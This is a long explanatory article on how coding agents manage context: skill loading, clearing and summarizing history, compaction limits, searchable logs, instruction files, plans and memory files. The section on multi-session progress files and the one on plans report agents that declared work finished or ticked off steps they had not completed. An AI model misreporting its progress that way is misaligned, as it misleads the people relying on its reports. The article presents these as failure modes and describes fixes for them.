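| 0 | 73.6 | 9.3 | 51.6 | 54.9 |
| 10 | 68.2 | 12.7 | 54.3 | 52.4 |
| 100 | 53.3 | 27.3 | 49.4 | 54.9 |
| 1,000 | 27.4 | 51.6 | 38.6 | 51.6 |

Stronger models had the same problem. On a smaller set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 opened only 30.9% of the needed skills, down from 81.3%, and GPT-5.4 opened 49.3%, down from 76.2%. Opus still solved almost as many tasks as before, so a developer who looked only at the final results could easily miss the drop.

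The models could usually recognize the right skills. When they only had to choose from the full list with 1,000 irrelevant skills, they picked 73.9% of the needed ones. On ten of the tasks, Liu and colleagues replaced the irrelevant entries with placeholders of about the same length, and the share of needed skills that the agent opened rose from 18.6% to 63.9%. So most of the harm came from the content of the descriptions rather than their length. Asking the agent to consider skills before starting helped less, raising the share to 44.6%. In one run with that prompt, the agent planned to load three skills but opened only the first and failed the task.

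More recent results are mixed. In *Learning by Doing* (2026), models such as Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna opened a skill in at least 93% of runs. Those skills came from earlier runs on similar tasks, which probably made them easy to recognize. *Mining Agent Skills from Production Traces* (2026) found that agents read a general workflow skill in every repetition for 62% to 88% of management consulting tasks, but for only 28% to 47% of law and investment banking tasks.

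An agent can also open a skill and still use it badly. *Demystifying Agent Skills* (2026) found that agents ignored or misapplied the guidance in 10% of runs with skills. Agents still do better with skills overall. Across the 18 setups in *SkillsBench* (2026), the benchmark that Liu and colleagues used, they solved 47.7% of trials with skills and 31.3% without them.

For a large library, picking skills in advance looks like the best fix so far. With 1,000 irrelevant skills, it brought the share of solved tasks back to 51.6% and cut the agent's average input from 1.95 million tokens per run to 497,000. Picking the skills took 36,000 tokens and a median of 19 seconds. But the agent can't see skills that weren't picked, even if it becomes clear halfway through the task that it needs one. With a small library, a user who knows which skill applies can load it by name, for example by typing `/`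 and the skill's name in Claude Code.

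## Shortening the history without losing access to it

Even an agent that reads selectively and keeps bulky results in files will eventually fill its context. The tax example added only 4,100 tokens in six steps, but a session that lasts all day can involve hundreds of calls. The harness then has to shorten text the model has already read, by deleting parts of it, replacing them with a summary, or both. After that, the files on disk largely determine what the agent can still find out.

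### Clearing old tool results

The simplest method is to delete old tool results and keep everything else. Anthropic's *Context editing* describes a version that developers can turn on for any Claude model. By default, it starts when the context exceeds 100,000 tokens, removes the oldest results first and keeps the three most recent. A short placeholder marks each removed result. Developers can exempt particular tools, such as web search.

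The tool calls stay in the context unless the developer clears them too. So the agent may lose the 120 lines it read from `invoice.py`, but it still has the command `sed -n '210,329p' src/billing/invoice.py` and can run it again.

Clearing invalidates the prompt cache from the first deleted result onward, so it makes sense to clear a lot at once. Suppose a context of 100,000 tokens consists of a 10,000-token fixed prompt, 60,000 tokens of old tool results and 30,000 tokens of other text. After clearing the results, the provider must write the other 30,000 tokens to the cache again. At the Mythos 5.1 prices, that makes the next call about 35 cents more expensive, and each later call saves 1.5 cents. Clearing pays for itself after about 24 calls, compared with more than 900 in the earlier example of deleting a single file. For this reason, Anthropic lets developers set a minimum amount to clear.

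Clearing is a form of selection, in which the harness keeps part of the text word for word and drops the rest. Tirmazi and colleagues list several other forms. LangChain has a function that drops whole messages, such as the oldest, and a program called LLMLingua deletes individual tokens that carry little information.

A harness can also shorten a tool result before adding it to the context. This preserves the cache, as *CoACT* (2026) points out, because nothing earlier changes. *SWE-Pruner Pro* (2026) removes individual lines, using values the model already computes when it processes the result to predict which lines are worth keeping. This improved the rate at which the model MiMo-V2-Flash fixed GitHub issues by 3.8%. The method needs access to the model's internals, which companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't give their customers.

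### Summarizing the conversation

Codex summarizes the conversation when it exceeds a token threshold. OpenAI doesn't publish the default thresholds, but *Mastering Context Compaction in Codex CLI* (2026) puts them at about 90% of the context window, or 900,000 tokens for GPT-5.4. In an early version, the user had to type `/compact`, and the model wrote a summary that replaced the history (Bolin, *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, 2026). Codex now compacts the history automatically through an OpenAI service, which returns a shorter list of items to replace it. One item is encrypted, so users can't read it.

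Claude Code first tries simpler steps, such as shortening large tool outputs, and summarizes the history only if those don't free enough space. According to Anthropic's documentation, it then rereads up to five of the files that Claude read or edited during the session, choosing the most recently modified. If a file is longer than 5,000 tokens, Claude Code restores only its path. It also reloads most of the material from the start of the session, such as the project's main CLAUDE.md. It doesn't reload rules that apply only to certain files, so Claude may work without them until it next accesses a matching file. Users can compact earlier than the default, or guide the summary with a command such as `/compact focus on the auth bug fix`.

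Anthropic's developer kit has a similar feature. Under its published prompt, the model's summary should cover the user's request, the current state of the work, important discoveries (including approaches that failed), the next steps, and other details worth preserving, such as the user's preferences. In Anthropic's example, the summary reduces a conversation of nearly 100,000 tokens to 2,000 or 3,000. Anthropic considers the feature less suitable for tasks that need precise recall of early details.

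Each new summary builds on the one before, so a lost detail doesn't come back by itself. Codex warns users that repeated compaction can make the model less accurate. A harness could avoid this by summarizing the full transcript again before every call, but Tirmazi and colleagues show that this is impractical, because turning 800,000 tokens of history into a 100,000-token summary with Claude Fable 5 would cost $13 and take about 26 minutes.

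*AutoCompact* (2026) points out that a trigger based on length may also fire in the middle of an unfinished step, when the agent still needs the evidence it has just collected. In *Context as a Tool*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025) let the agent decide to compact when it reached a milestone. The model they trained to do this solved 57.6% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified, significantly more than agents with fixed compaction rules.

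### Keeping a way back

Ji's rule for Manus is to remove text only if its path or address stays in the context. Clearing the output of a file read but keeping the command follows this rule, as does replacing a long file with its path after compaction.

Some results are harder to restore. If the agent runs a test, edits the code and then loses the test output, rerunning the test shows only how the new code behaves. A web page can change, and an agent should not repeat a deployment command just to see its output. In these cases the harness has to save the result itself. *An Empirical Cost Attribution of Context-Compression Gateways in Multi-Turn Coding Agents* (2026) describes a program that compresses each tool result to about 26% of its size and keeps the exact original for the agent to request.

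Manus leaves failed actions and their error messages in the context because Ji found that this makes the model less likely to repeat a mistake. A rule that clears the oldest results first will eventually remove these errors, so they need particular care.

Cursor saves the whole conversation. When it summarizes, according to Katz, it gives the agent a reference to a file with the chat history, which the agent can search for details missing from the summary. The experimental Codex feature for searching earlier context windows serves the same purpose. But the agent has to realize that something is missing. If a summary mentions only that the rounding bug is fixed, the agent has no reason to check whether the user had ruled out a particular fix.

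### How small can a summary be?

Tirmazi and colleagues worked out how much a compacted context has to contain to answer later questions. They describe compaction as a game:

1. An adversary chooses a set of items, such as file names, error messages or decisions.
2. The player looks at the items and produces a compacted context that fits a fixed budget.
3. A question arrives, and the player has to answer it from the compacted context alone.

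In the selection game, the player can only choose which items to keep, while in the generation game, the player can write any message that fits. Clearing tool results is selection, and writing a summary is generation. Tirmazi and colleagues classify Codex and Gemini CLI as using only generation, and Claude Code and OpenCode as using both.

Their main theorem states that the smallest budget in the generation game at a given error rate equals the one-way communication complexity of a much older problem. In that problem, Alice has some data, and Bob has a question about it. Alice sends Bob a single message without knowing the question, and Bob has to answer from that message. The one-way communication complexity is the smallest number of bits that lets Bob answer with at most that error rate.

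The proof is short because the two problems have the same parts. The model call that writes the summary is Alice, and the later call that reads it is Bob. Any way of writing and reading a summary is thus a way for Alice and Bob to communicate, and vice versa. The theorem lets researchers apply decades of results about communication to compaction.

Selecting parts of a history to keep sometimes takes more space than generating a new message. Suppose an agent has opened some of n possible files, each with a name that takes log₂ n bits to write down, and must later report exactly which ones it opened. Selection has to keep the name of every opened file, which can take up to n log₂ n bits. A generated message can use n bits, one for each possible file, set to 1 if the agent opened it and 0 if it didn't.

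A selector can keep only the names of files that the agent opened. For the answer always to be right, each of the 2ⁿ possible sets of opened files needs a different selection. There are only 2ⁿ possible selections, so one of the sets must use the selection that contains every name. Only the set of all n files can use it, and keeping all n names takes n·log₂ n bits. With 1,024 files, selection needs a budget of 10,240 bits and generation needs 1,024.

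These results are about information, so they don't guarantee that a language model can write or read the ideal message, but the lower limits hold for any model, however capable.

### Remembering 15,000 web addresses

An agent that has seen a long list of items and later needs to check whether a given item was on it can use a Bloom filter, which takes little space. The filter starts as a row of zeros. For each item, a program computes several positions from the item's text and sets those positions to 1. To check an item later, the program computes its positions again. If any are still 0, the item wasn't on the list. If all are 1, the item probably was, but other items may have set those positions by chance.

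To wrongly accept at most a share ε of the items that weren't on the list, a Bloom filter needs about

1.44 · log₂(1/ε)

bits per item. For an error of 1%, that is 9.6 bits, so 15,000 items take about 144,000 bits, or 18 kB. No method that always recognizes the listed items can guarantee that error rate with less than about 6.6 bits per item, or 12.5 kB in total.

Tirmazi and colleagues gave 15,000 web addresses, about 910 kB of text, to Anthropic's compaction service with Claude Opus 4.8. They stated in the prompt that the summary would be used only to check whether a given address was on the list. They then asked 200 questions, half of them about listed addresses, and ran the test three times. After compaction, the model was wrong 50.5%, 53.5% and 55.5% of the time, no better than guessing. With the full list in its context, it was wrong only 2% of the time.

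The summaries were about 1.8 kB long, a tenth the size of the 18 kB filter. Their size is only part of the explanation, since a 1.8 kB Bloom filter would have been wrong about a third of the time. The summaries mostly described the list in general terms, mentioning its many fake PayPal pages and genealogy sites. Copying out addresses wouldn't have helped much, because only about 30 would have fit.

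A model without tools probably can't calculate a Bloom filter, and Tirmazi and colleagues leave open whether it could read one. They tested one service on one kind of question, and another prompt or model might do better. Summarizing is also usually easier than this test, since few users will ask about 15,000 separate facts.

The other example is closer to everyday programming. An agent lists the outside packages that a project uses and then compacts its context. Later, the user supplies a list of packages with known security flaws and asks whether the project uses any of them. The user's list could name any package, so the agent can be sure of answering correctly only if its summary identifies every package in the project. Such a summary can't be much smaller than the agent's original list.

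### Why a file escapes the limit

The theorem applies when the summary is the agent's only source. If the 15,000 addresses are in a file, the agent can wait for the question and then run a command such as this one:

`grep -cFx "http://example.com/login" urls.txt`

The command prints the number of lines that match the address exactly. If it prints 0, the address isn't on the list. The command and its result take perhaps 30 tokens, and the answer is exact. The same command would work on a list of 15 million addresses.

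In the communication problem, Bob can now ask Alice a question instead of relying on a message she wrote in advance. The full 910 kB list is still on the disk, but the context needs to hold only its path and the one answer that turned out to matter. The same is true of the list of packages, which most projects already keep in a file.

### Clearing compared with summarizing

For an agent that fixes bugs, the choice between clearing and summarizing seems to make little difference. *The Complexity Trap* (Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues, 2025) compared the two using SWE-agent on the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified. Clearing kept the tool results from the last ten turns. Summarizing condensed 21 turns at a time and also kept the last ten unchanged. The table shows the share of issues solved and the average cost per issue.

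| Model | Full history | Clearing | Summarizing |
| :--- | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| Qwen3-32B | 17.0% ($1.12) | 15.0% ($0.55) | 16.0% ($0.50) |
| Qwen3-32B, with reasoning | 23.0% ($0.51) | 24.6% ($0.46) | 24.8% ($0.51) |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 53.4% ($1.29) | 54.8% ($0.61) | 53.8% ($0.64) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.8% ($0.41) | 35.6% ($0.18) | 36.0% ($0.24) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 40.4% ($0.56) | 36.4% ($0.24) | 31.4% ($0.25) |

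Clearing was cheapest in four of the five rows and solved about as many issues as summarizing. But both methods made the model in the last row significantly worse.

Clearing works well because tool results made up about 84% of the tokens in an average SWE-agent turn. If each turn adds 2,000 tokens, the full history reaches 200,000 tokens after 100 turns. With clearing, which keeps only the last ten results, it reaches about 49,000 tokens, of which 32,000 are the model's own text. That text keeps growing, so a long enough session still needs a summary. Lindenbauer and colleagues found that combining the two methods cost 7% less than clearing alone and 11% less than summarizing alone.

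*An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger comparison, covering 176 combinations of model, benchmark and harness settings. It tests four open-weight models: three sizes of Nemotron-3 (30, 120 and 550 billion parameters) and Mistral Medium 3.5. The benchmarks are SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks. The table shows the average share of SWE-bench issues that the four models solved at each of four context window sizes.

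| Method | 32,000 tokens | 64,000 | 96,000 | 128,000 |
| :--- | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| None (the run ends when the window is full) | 10.0% | 34.3% | 45.2% | 48.1% |
| Clearing | 44.9% | 50.4% | 50.1% | 50.8% |
| Clearing, with a recall tool | 45.7% | 50.0% | 50.6% | 51.4% |
| Summarizing | 46.3% | 51.1% | 51.1% | 50.0% |
| Clearing with a recall tool, then summarizing | 45.7% | 49.3% | 50.9% | 50.9% |

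In a small window, shortening the history by any of the four methods worked far better than not shortening it, and the methods hardly differed. The benefit came mostly from preventing overflow. Without shortening, 78.7% of SWE-bench runs overflowed the smallest window and 8.7% overflowed the largest, and with any of the methods, no run overflowed. Agents with shortened histories otherwise behaved much like those without, but they had time to edit and test the code. A model with a million-token window would probably gain little from shortening on tasks of this length.

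The combined method had the lowest average cost at every window size. It cleared tool results once the context filled 60% of the usable window and wrote a summary only if the context still filled 85% of it. Because clearing was often enough, the harness made fewer calls to write summaries. Fan and colleagues priced only input and output tokens, so their figures appear to leave out caching discounts. Those discounts would make frequent clearing less attractive.

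### Agents rarely asked for the original text

The recall tool in that study let the model recover cleared results, as Manus and Cursor do. The harness saved each cleared result to disk and left its number in the context. The model could then call the tool with that number to get the exact text back.

The models hardly used the tool. In 36 of the 64 settings that offered it, no model called it. The models averaged 0.54 calls per task with the smallest window and 0.007 with the largest. Clearing with the tool scored higher than clearing without it in 15 comparisons, lower in 14 and the same in 3, and its average score was 0.36 points lower. Nemotron-3 30B made most of the calls. In the setting where it used the tool most, more than four times per task, it scored 3.4 points lower than without the tool.

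The agents without the recall tool also had access to old text, so this result doesn't show that such access is useless. Their placeholder included a suggestion to read the file or run the command again, and the repository was still on disk. The recall tool offered a copy of what the agent had seen earlier, but the current version of a file is usually more useful. The study is therefore good evidence against building a special recall tool for short bug fixes, but weak evidence about long sessions or results that the agent can't reproduce.

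Fan and colleagues also tested agents that had only a shell, without special tools for reading, searching and editing files. These agents used the largest window and the combined method. The table gives the share of tasks solved.

| Model | SWE-bench, all tools | SWE-bench, shell only | Terminal-Bench, all tools | Terminal-Bench, shell only |
| :--- | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| Nemotron-3 30B | 25.2% | 10.2% | 13.5% | 3.4% |
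| Nemotron-3 120B | 44.0% | 42.4% | 28.1% | 23.6% |
| Nemotron-3 550B | 65.8% | 69.4% | 44.9% | 50.6% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 68.6% | 45.4% | 37.1% | 43.8% |

The largest Nemotron model did better with only a shell, at less than half the cost on SWE-bench, because it combined several operations in one command. The smallest Nemotron model often called tools that no longer existed, which ended 66% of its shell-only runs on Terminal-Bench. Mistral did well with only a shell on command-line tasks, but it ended a third of its SWE-bench runs without editing a file. Whether an agent needs tools beyond a shell therefore depends on the model and the task. Each model attempted each task only once per setting, so the smaller differences on Terminal-Bench could be due to chance.

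### A log that the agent searches with code

*PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found a large benefit from access to the full history. Its harness adds every action and its result to `logs.txt` without summarizing, and the agent searches the file with grep or Python.

The main test of the log used the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which the agent must work out the rules of each game by playing. Each game shows a board of 64 by 64 colored cells, and the score depends on how many actions the agent needs compared with a person. Codex with GPT-5.5 scored 41.2% with the log and 24.0% without it. Across GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Fable 5, the log raised scores by an average of 18 percentage points.

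The log helped most in games where the current board doesn't reveal the rules. In one of them, the agent "rewinds" to create ghosts that repeat its earlier paths, and the log of a single run could exceed 320,000 lines. In another game, where the agent moves two blocks through a maze, it scored 100% in all five runs with the log and averaged 34.2% without it. On simpler puzzles, the agent did well with or without the log.

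The agent often used the log as data for a program. In one game, Fable 5 wrote a simulator based on its guess about the rules, then a script that replayed the logged actions in the simulator and compared the predicted boards with the real ones. The comparison led it to correct one of its rules. It could not have run this check from a summary that kept only the important moves.

The way the agent could read the log mattered a great deal:

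| Tools available to GPT-5.5 | Score |
| :--- | ---: |
| Reading files | 23.1% |
| Reading and grep | 27.2% |
| Reading, grep and Python | 38.3% |
| All of these, plus writing and editing files | 41.2% |

An agent that could only read the log did no better than an agent with every tool and no log. The agent's notes to itself added little. When Fox and colleagues deleted the agent's other files after every call, the score fell from 41.2% to 40.7% with the log and from 24.0% to 19.9% without it.

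The log also made early compaction safer. When the threshold was lowered from 244,000 tokens to 64,000, the agent with the log scored 44.3%, within the margin of error of its earlier result. The agent without the log got steadily worse as the threshold fell. The lower threshold nearly halved the input, from 46.4 million tokens per game to 24.3 million, but the cost per game hardly changed from about $35 at the default threshold, because a smaller share of the input came from the cache.

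The closest competing harness for GPT-5.5, WorldModeler, scored 45.1% but used 5.8 times as many tokens, weighted by price. Fable 5 with the log and a larger allowance of 2,000 actions per game scored 94.6% on all 25 games for about $1,500. It scored 97.4% for $1,750 when the better of two attempts was counted. A harness called Schema reached 99.0% for at least $6,447.

The log also helped across separate attempts at NetHack, a long dungeon game in which death is permanent. GPT-5.6 played the same dungeon five times in a row, and its best attempt averaged 24.5% progress with the log and 13.5% without it. In the first attempt, with no earlier attempts to learn from, the log made only a modest difference.

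### Why the two studies disagree

The most important difference is probably whether the agent could get the information another way. A bug-fixing agent can reopen a file, but a game-playing agent without a log can see an earlier board only by replaying the moves, which uses up actions and lowers its score. *When the harness decides success* (2026) cites another study in which simply deleting old observations cut an agent's success rate from 56.7% to 22.0% on ALFWorld, a text game about household chores. Keeping the agent's plan didn't make up for the loss. The paper also notes that neither Fan and colleagues nor the ALFWorld study separated information the agent could look up again from information it couldn't.

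An agent fixing a bug also needs its history less than an agent playing a game does. The cause of a bug is usually somewhere in the current code, so an old search result loses most of its value once the agent has moved on. The board in an ARC-AGI-3 game doesn't show the rules, so the agent has to infer them from the results of many earlier moves. The tasks also differ in length. Fan and colleagues stopped every run after 300 steps, while NetHack runs exceeded 10,000 actions.

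To use the recall tool, the model had to know a result's number and guess that it would be useful. The tool then returned that one result in full, which put the bulky text back into the context. With the log, one Python script could go through thousands of entries and print only a few lines. The low score for reading alone suggests that much of the benefit comes from this filtering.

Fox and colleagues also told the agent to read the log every time they called the agent. In Fan and colleagues' study, the placeholders listed the recall tool as one option, alongside reading the file or running the command again. Agents often ignore skills that they haven't been told to use, so this difference could explain some of the gap. The two studies also used different models, but a lack of ability probably doesn't explain why agents ignored the recall tool, since the stronger models in Fan and colleagues'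 study used it least.

For an ordinary bug fix, clearing old results but keeping the commands is probably enough. A full log is more likely to help with work such as tracking down a fault that appears once in fifty test runs, where the evidence is spread over many results that the agent can't reproduce. Neither study tested that kind of programming task.

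## Instruction files, plans and memory files

People and agents write instruction files, plans and memory files for an agent to read later. These are shorter than logs, and the writer has to choose what to record, whereas a log grows without anyone making that choice. The three differ mainly in who writes them and how long they last.

| | Instruction file | Plan or to-do list | Memory file |
| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
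| Usual author | Developers, sometimes starting from an agent's draft | The agent | The agent |
| Lifetime | As long as the repository | One task | Many sessions |
| When the model gets it | At the start of every session | Each time the agent rewrites or rereads it | When the agent or the harness opens it |
| Who may change it | Anyone who can change the repository | The agent, or a separate planning agent | The agent, in some products only with the user's approval |
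| How it goes out of date | The code, the tools or the models change | A discovery makes a step pointless, or the agent ticks off unfinished work | The code changes, or the note was wrong from the start |

### What developers put in instruction files

The harness puts an instruction file such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md into the context automatically, whereas the agent has to open a skill itself and may fail to do so. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of more than 60,000 open-source repositories that have an instruction file. Many harnesses offer a command, often `/init`, that tells the agent to explore the repository and write a first version of the file.

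Instruction files typically describe the repository, list the commands for building and testing, and set rules for style and design. Gloaguen and colleagues examined developer-written files for 12 Python repositories. Eight had a codebase overview section, and four of those described the folders one by one. Across the tasks in the study, the files averaged 641 words and ranged from 24 to 2,003.

A 641-word instruction file takes perhaps 850 tokens. Sending it with every call in a 50-call run costs about 1.5 cents at Claude Fable 5.2's prices with caching. An instruction file can still make a run much more expensive, mostly because the agent does more work to follow the instructions.

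Instruction files go out of date. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends maintaining them like configuration, citing a README for a library of skills that contained three inconsistent counts. An instruction can also become unnecessary once models no longer have the weakness it was meant to correct. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 used to finish tasks too early as it neared its context limit, so Anthropic added context resets to its harness. The article warns that assumptions about models' weaknesses can go stale as models improve, and the same presumably applies to a line in AGENTS.md that tells the agent not to stop early.

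### Do instruction files help?

Gloaguen and colleagues tested four agents on 300 GitHub issues from SWE-bench Lite and on 138 new tasks from the 12 repositories. Each agent attempted each task once without an instruction file and once with an agent-generated file. On the new tasks, each agent also made one attempt with the developers' own file. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved.

| Agent | SWE-bench, no file | SWE-bench, generated | New tasks, no file | New tasks, generated | New tasks, developers' file |
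| :--- | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.5 | 59.9 | 58.7 | 73.2 | 65.2 | 70.3 |
| Codex, GPT-5.2 | 56.6 | 54.4 | 65.2 | 68.1 | 68.1 |
| Codex, GPT-5.1 mini | 47.7 | 47.6 | 54.3 | 50.7 | 55.8 |
| Qwen Code, Qwen3-30B | 31.1 | 32.4 | 45.7 | 47.1 | 53.6 |

Generated files lowered the average success rate by 0.5 points on SWE-bench and by about 2 points on the new tasks. The developers' files raised it by 2.4 points. None of these changes was statistically significant, although the developers' files did significantly better than the generated ones. Costs rose more clearly, by 20% and 23% with generated files and by about 19% with the developers' files.

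The agents did act on the instructions. They ran uv, a Python package manager, 1.6 times per task when a file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times when the file didn't. With a file, they also ran more tests, searched more and read more files, which explains most of the extra cost. Removing the section on testing from the generated files made GPT-5.2's runs 16% to 21% cheaper without significantly changing its success rate.

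The overviews didn't help agents find the relevant files sooner. Agents with an instruction file took about as many steps as agents without one to reach the first file that the real fix had changed. GPT-5.1 mini took more steps with one, partly because it searched for the instruction file and read it again, sometimes repeatedly, although the text was already in its context.

Generated files may fail because they repeat what the repository already contains. When Gloaguen and colleagues deleted all other documentation, generated files raised the success rate by 2.7% on average and did better than files written by developers. (The researchers left Claude Code out of this test to save money.) This could explain why some developers report that an instruction file helped, since many small projects have little documentation.

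Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, ran a smaller study with newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5, on up to 17 tasks from three Python repositories, with three runs per task and setting. In one setting the agent had no guidance, in another the harness supplied the whole AGENTS.md, and in the third the agent could choose to open a set of wiki files.

| Agent | No guidance | Whole AGENTS.md | Wiki files on demand |
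| :--- | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| Claude Code | 53.3% | 55.6% | 55.6% |
| Codex | 58.8% | 56.9% | 52.9% |

The differences are well within what chance could produce, but the study is too small to rule out a modest benefit. Khatri estimates that reliably detecting a 10-point difference would take 120 to 200 tasks.

Khatri also examined runs that came close to passing. In one, the agent was supposed to refresh a login token before it expired, but instead wrote code that tried again after a failure. In another, the agent knew the rule it had to enforce but connected the check incorrectly. Khatri concludes that the agents lacked skill in these cases and that no fact about the repository would have helped. When Khatri reran the two tasks most closely related to project conventions, AGENTS.md never turned a failure into a pass.

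One instruction did seem to save time. The file for the opshin compiler included a warning that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. With the file in its context, Claude Code ran the full suite 2.4 times per run instead of 3.7 and finished 23% sooner. This result comes from only five tasks, and Codex showed no such effect.

An earlier study, which Khatri summarizes, found that AGENTS.md files reduced running time and output. Khatri suggests that Gloaguen and colleagues might have reached a different result because they tested different families of agents. That can't be the whole explanation, because they tested both Codex and Claude Code, and costs rose for both.

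Vercel's success with an index in AGENTS.md probably doesn't contradict these findings, because Vercel tested new features that the models were unlikely to know. An agent working on an ordinary Python project can usually learn what it needs from the code. Gloaguen and colleagues advise developers to include only requirements that the repository doesn't already document, such as an unusual convention. A developer following that advice would keep the warning about the slow tests but remove the overview of the folders.

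In both studies, a task counts as solved if the tests pass. A team may also want code that follows its own style and adds no new dependencies, which most tests don't check. Agents generally follow instruction files, so one that asks for these things could be worth its cost even if it doesn't raise the success rate.

### Plans and to-do lists

For complicated tasks, Manus used to create a file called `todo.md` and rewrite it after each step, ticking off what it had finished. Ji explains that this was meant to direct the model's attention. After 40 calls that each add 2,000 tokens, the user's request is 80,000 tokens back, and the model may give it less weight than more recent text. Rewriting the list makes the goal and the remaining steps the newest text in the context, which matters more here than storing the list on disk.

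Ji gives no measurements of the benefit, but later said in an October 2025 webinar that updating the `todo.md` list took up perhaps a third of all actions in some early tasks (*Transcribed Webinar on Context Engineering By YiChao (Peak) Ji From Manus*). Manus has since replaced `todo.md` with a separate agent that manages the plan.

Others kept the idea but reduced the overhead. Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code all have a dedicated tool for updating a plan, and a model that can make several tool calls at once can update the plan while it does other work. In the same webinar, Lance Martin of LangChain described a research agent that saves its plan before it starts searching. The harness can then put the plan back at the end of the context just before the agent writes its report, so that the goal is recent when the agent starts writing.

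A plan becomes wrong as the agent learns more. If step 4 is to fix `invoice.py` and step 2 shows that the fault is in `money.py`, the agent has to revise the plan to avoid a pointless edit. The agent may also tick off a step it hasn't finished. *StateM* (2026) replaces the list of steps with stages and conditions for moving between them. The agent and the user can see and edit these stages, and the harness enforces the conditions, so the agent can't move on just by declaring a stage complete. The paper recommends this for long tasks with serious consequences, and suggests that a short task may need little more than an instruction file.

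### Progress files for work that spans many sessions

A plan for one task can stay in the context, but a large project may need dozens of sessions, each starting with an empty context. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025) compares this to engineers working in shifts, where each new engineer remembers nothing of the previous shift.

Anthropic's solution was to use the first session only for preparation. An initializer agent creates three files:

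- `init.sh` starts the development servers and runs basic tests.
- `feature_list.json` lists what the finished program must do, often in more than 200 items, and records the status of each.
- `claude-progress.txt` is a log in which each session records what it has done.

In each later session, the agent reads the progress file and the git history, works on one feature and updates the files before the session ends. The git history makes the progress file more trustworthy because it contains the changes themselves, not just an agent's account of them.

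*Effective harnesses for long-running agents* also describes how this kind of work can fail. In some later sessions, agents saw how much was already built and wrongly declared the whole project finished. A list of 200 items makes that mistake less likely because it still shows the unfinished ones. Agents also marked features as done after testing small pieces of code, without noticing that the user interface didn't work. In a later design, Anthropic used separate agents for planning, writing the code and evaluating it, so the agent that built a feature was no longer the only one judging whether it worked.

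### A memory file and the session that reads it

A progress file belongs to one project, but Anthropic also offers a more general memory tool, launched in beta with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model uses tool calls to save notes in files outside the context window and read them back, including in later sessions. Anthropic illustrates the value of notes with an agent that plays Pokémon. Without being told what to record, the agent drew maps and noted which attacks worked against which opponents. It also kept counts over thousands of steps, such as how many levels its Pikachu had gained toward a target of 10. After its context was cleared, it read the notes and continued playing.

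In a coding project, a memory file might look like this invented one, which continues the tax example:

```
# Negative tax bug
Updated 3 December 2026, after commit 7c1f9e2

Goal: no invoice or refund may stop with "negative tax amount".
Cause: round_tax in src/shared/money.py rounded some refunds below zero.
Fixed in 7c1f9e2. Ran pytest tests/billing: all passed.
Ruled out: forcing the tax to zero in invoice.py. It broke credit notes.
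Not checked: src/reports/export.py also calls round_tax.
```

The next day, a user asks a new session to finish the job. The session could go like this:

1. The harness loads the instruction file, which tells the agent to look in the folder `memory` before it changes any billing code.
2. The agent reads the note, which takes about 150 tokens.
3. It runs `git log --oneline 7c1f9e2..HEAD -- src/shared/money.py`. If this prints nothing, no later commit on this branch has changed the file. If it lists any commits, the agent reads `round_tax` again before it relies on the note.
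4. It runs `pytest tests/billing` to confirm that the fix still works.
5. It opens the lines around `round_tax` in `export.py`, which is the work that remains.
6. It replaces the last line of the note with what it found, and updates the date and the commit.

Without the note, the agent would have to repeat most of the 4,100-token search from the first session. The line about `invoice.py` may be even more useful. A repository usually contains no trace of a fix that someone tried and abandoned, so a new agent could easily try it again.

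### How much do summaries of earlier work help?

In *SWE Context Bench*, Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured whether agents can use earlier work on related problems. They ran Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 on 1,100 programming tasks and saved the trajectories. They then gave five agents 376 related tasks, found through links between GitHub issues and pull requests. In 113 of these, one pull request had resolved both the old problem and the new one, so the earlier work should have been highly relevant.

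Each agent tried the related tasks with no information about earlier work, and again with an "oracle" summary, which was the final summary of the right earlier run. The agent was given this summary, which was about 217 tokens long, and didn't have to find it.

| Model | Solved without summary | Solved with summary | Cost per task without | Cost per task with |
| :--- | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: |
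| GPT-5.3 Codex | 22.60% | 23.94% | $0.31 | $0.27 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.68% | 23.40% | $0.67 | $0.55 |
| MiniMax 2.7 | 19.68% | 22.07% | $0.65 | $0.46 |
| Qwen3.5-plus | 16.22% | 21.54% | $0.33 | $0.18 |
| GLM-5 | 18.35% | 19.41% | $0.58 | $0.48 |

For GPT-5.3 Codex, the best of the five models, the gain is five tasks out of 376. Costs fall more consistently, by 13% to 45%. The summaries were ideal only in that they came from the right task. Zhu and colleagues deliberately didn't check whether the earlier run had succeeded, so some summaries probably described a failed fix. All of them came from Sonnet 4.5, which may have made them less useful to a stronger model.

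Choosing the wrong summary can hurt an agent's performance. On 99 of the Python tasks, Sonnet 4.5 solved 26.3% with no earlier work and 34.3% with the right summary. When it could choose from all the summaries itself, it solved 22.2% and found the right summary for only about a third of the tasks. With the whole trajectory of the right task, which averaged more than 25,000 tokens, it solved one more task than with no earlier work. Dedicated memory systems, which extract facts from old sessions and search them by meaning, scored between 24.2% and 30.3%. Most of these gaps are small for a sample of 99 tasks, but Zhu and colleagues did find that errors in an earlier run could mislead the agent.

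Like a full log, memory matters much more when the agent can't get the information another way. *Memorizing Who, Knowing How* (Qin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark in which a personal assistant serves the same user for 25 sessions. Later requests leave out preferences and procedures that the user explained earlier. On tasks that involved operating applications, the assistant succeeded 83.9% of the time with ideal memory and 22.4% of the time with Claude Code's own memory.

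### Keeping notes during a long task

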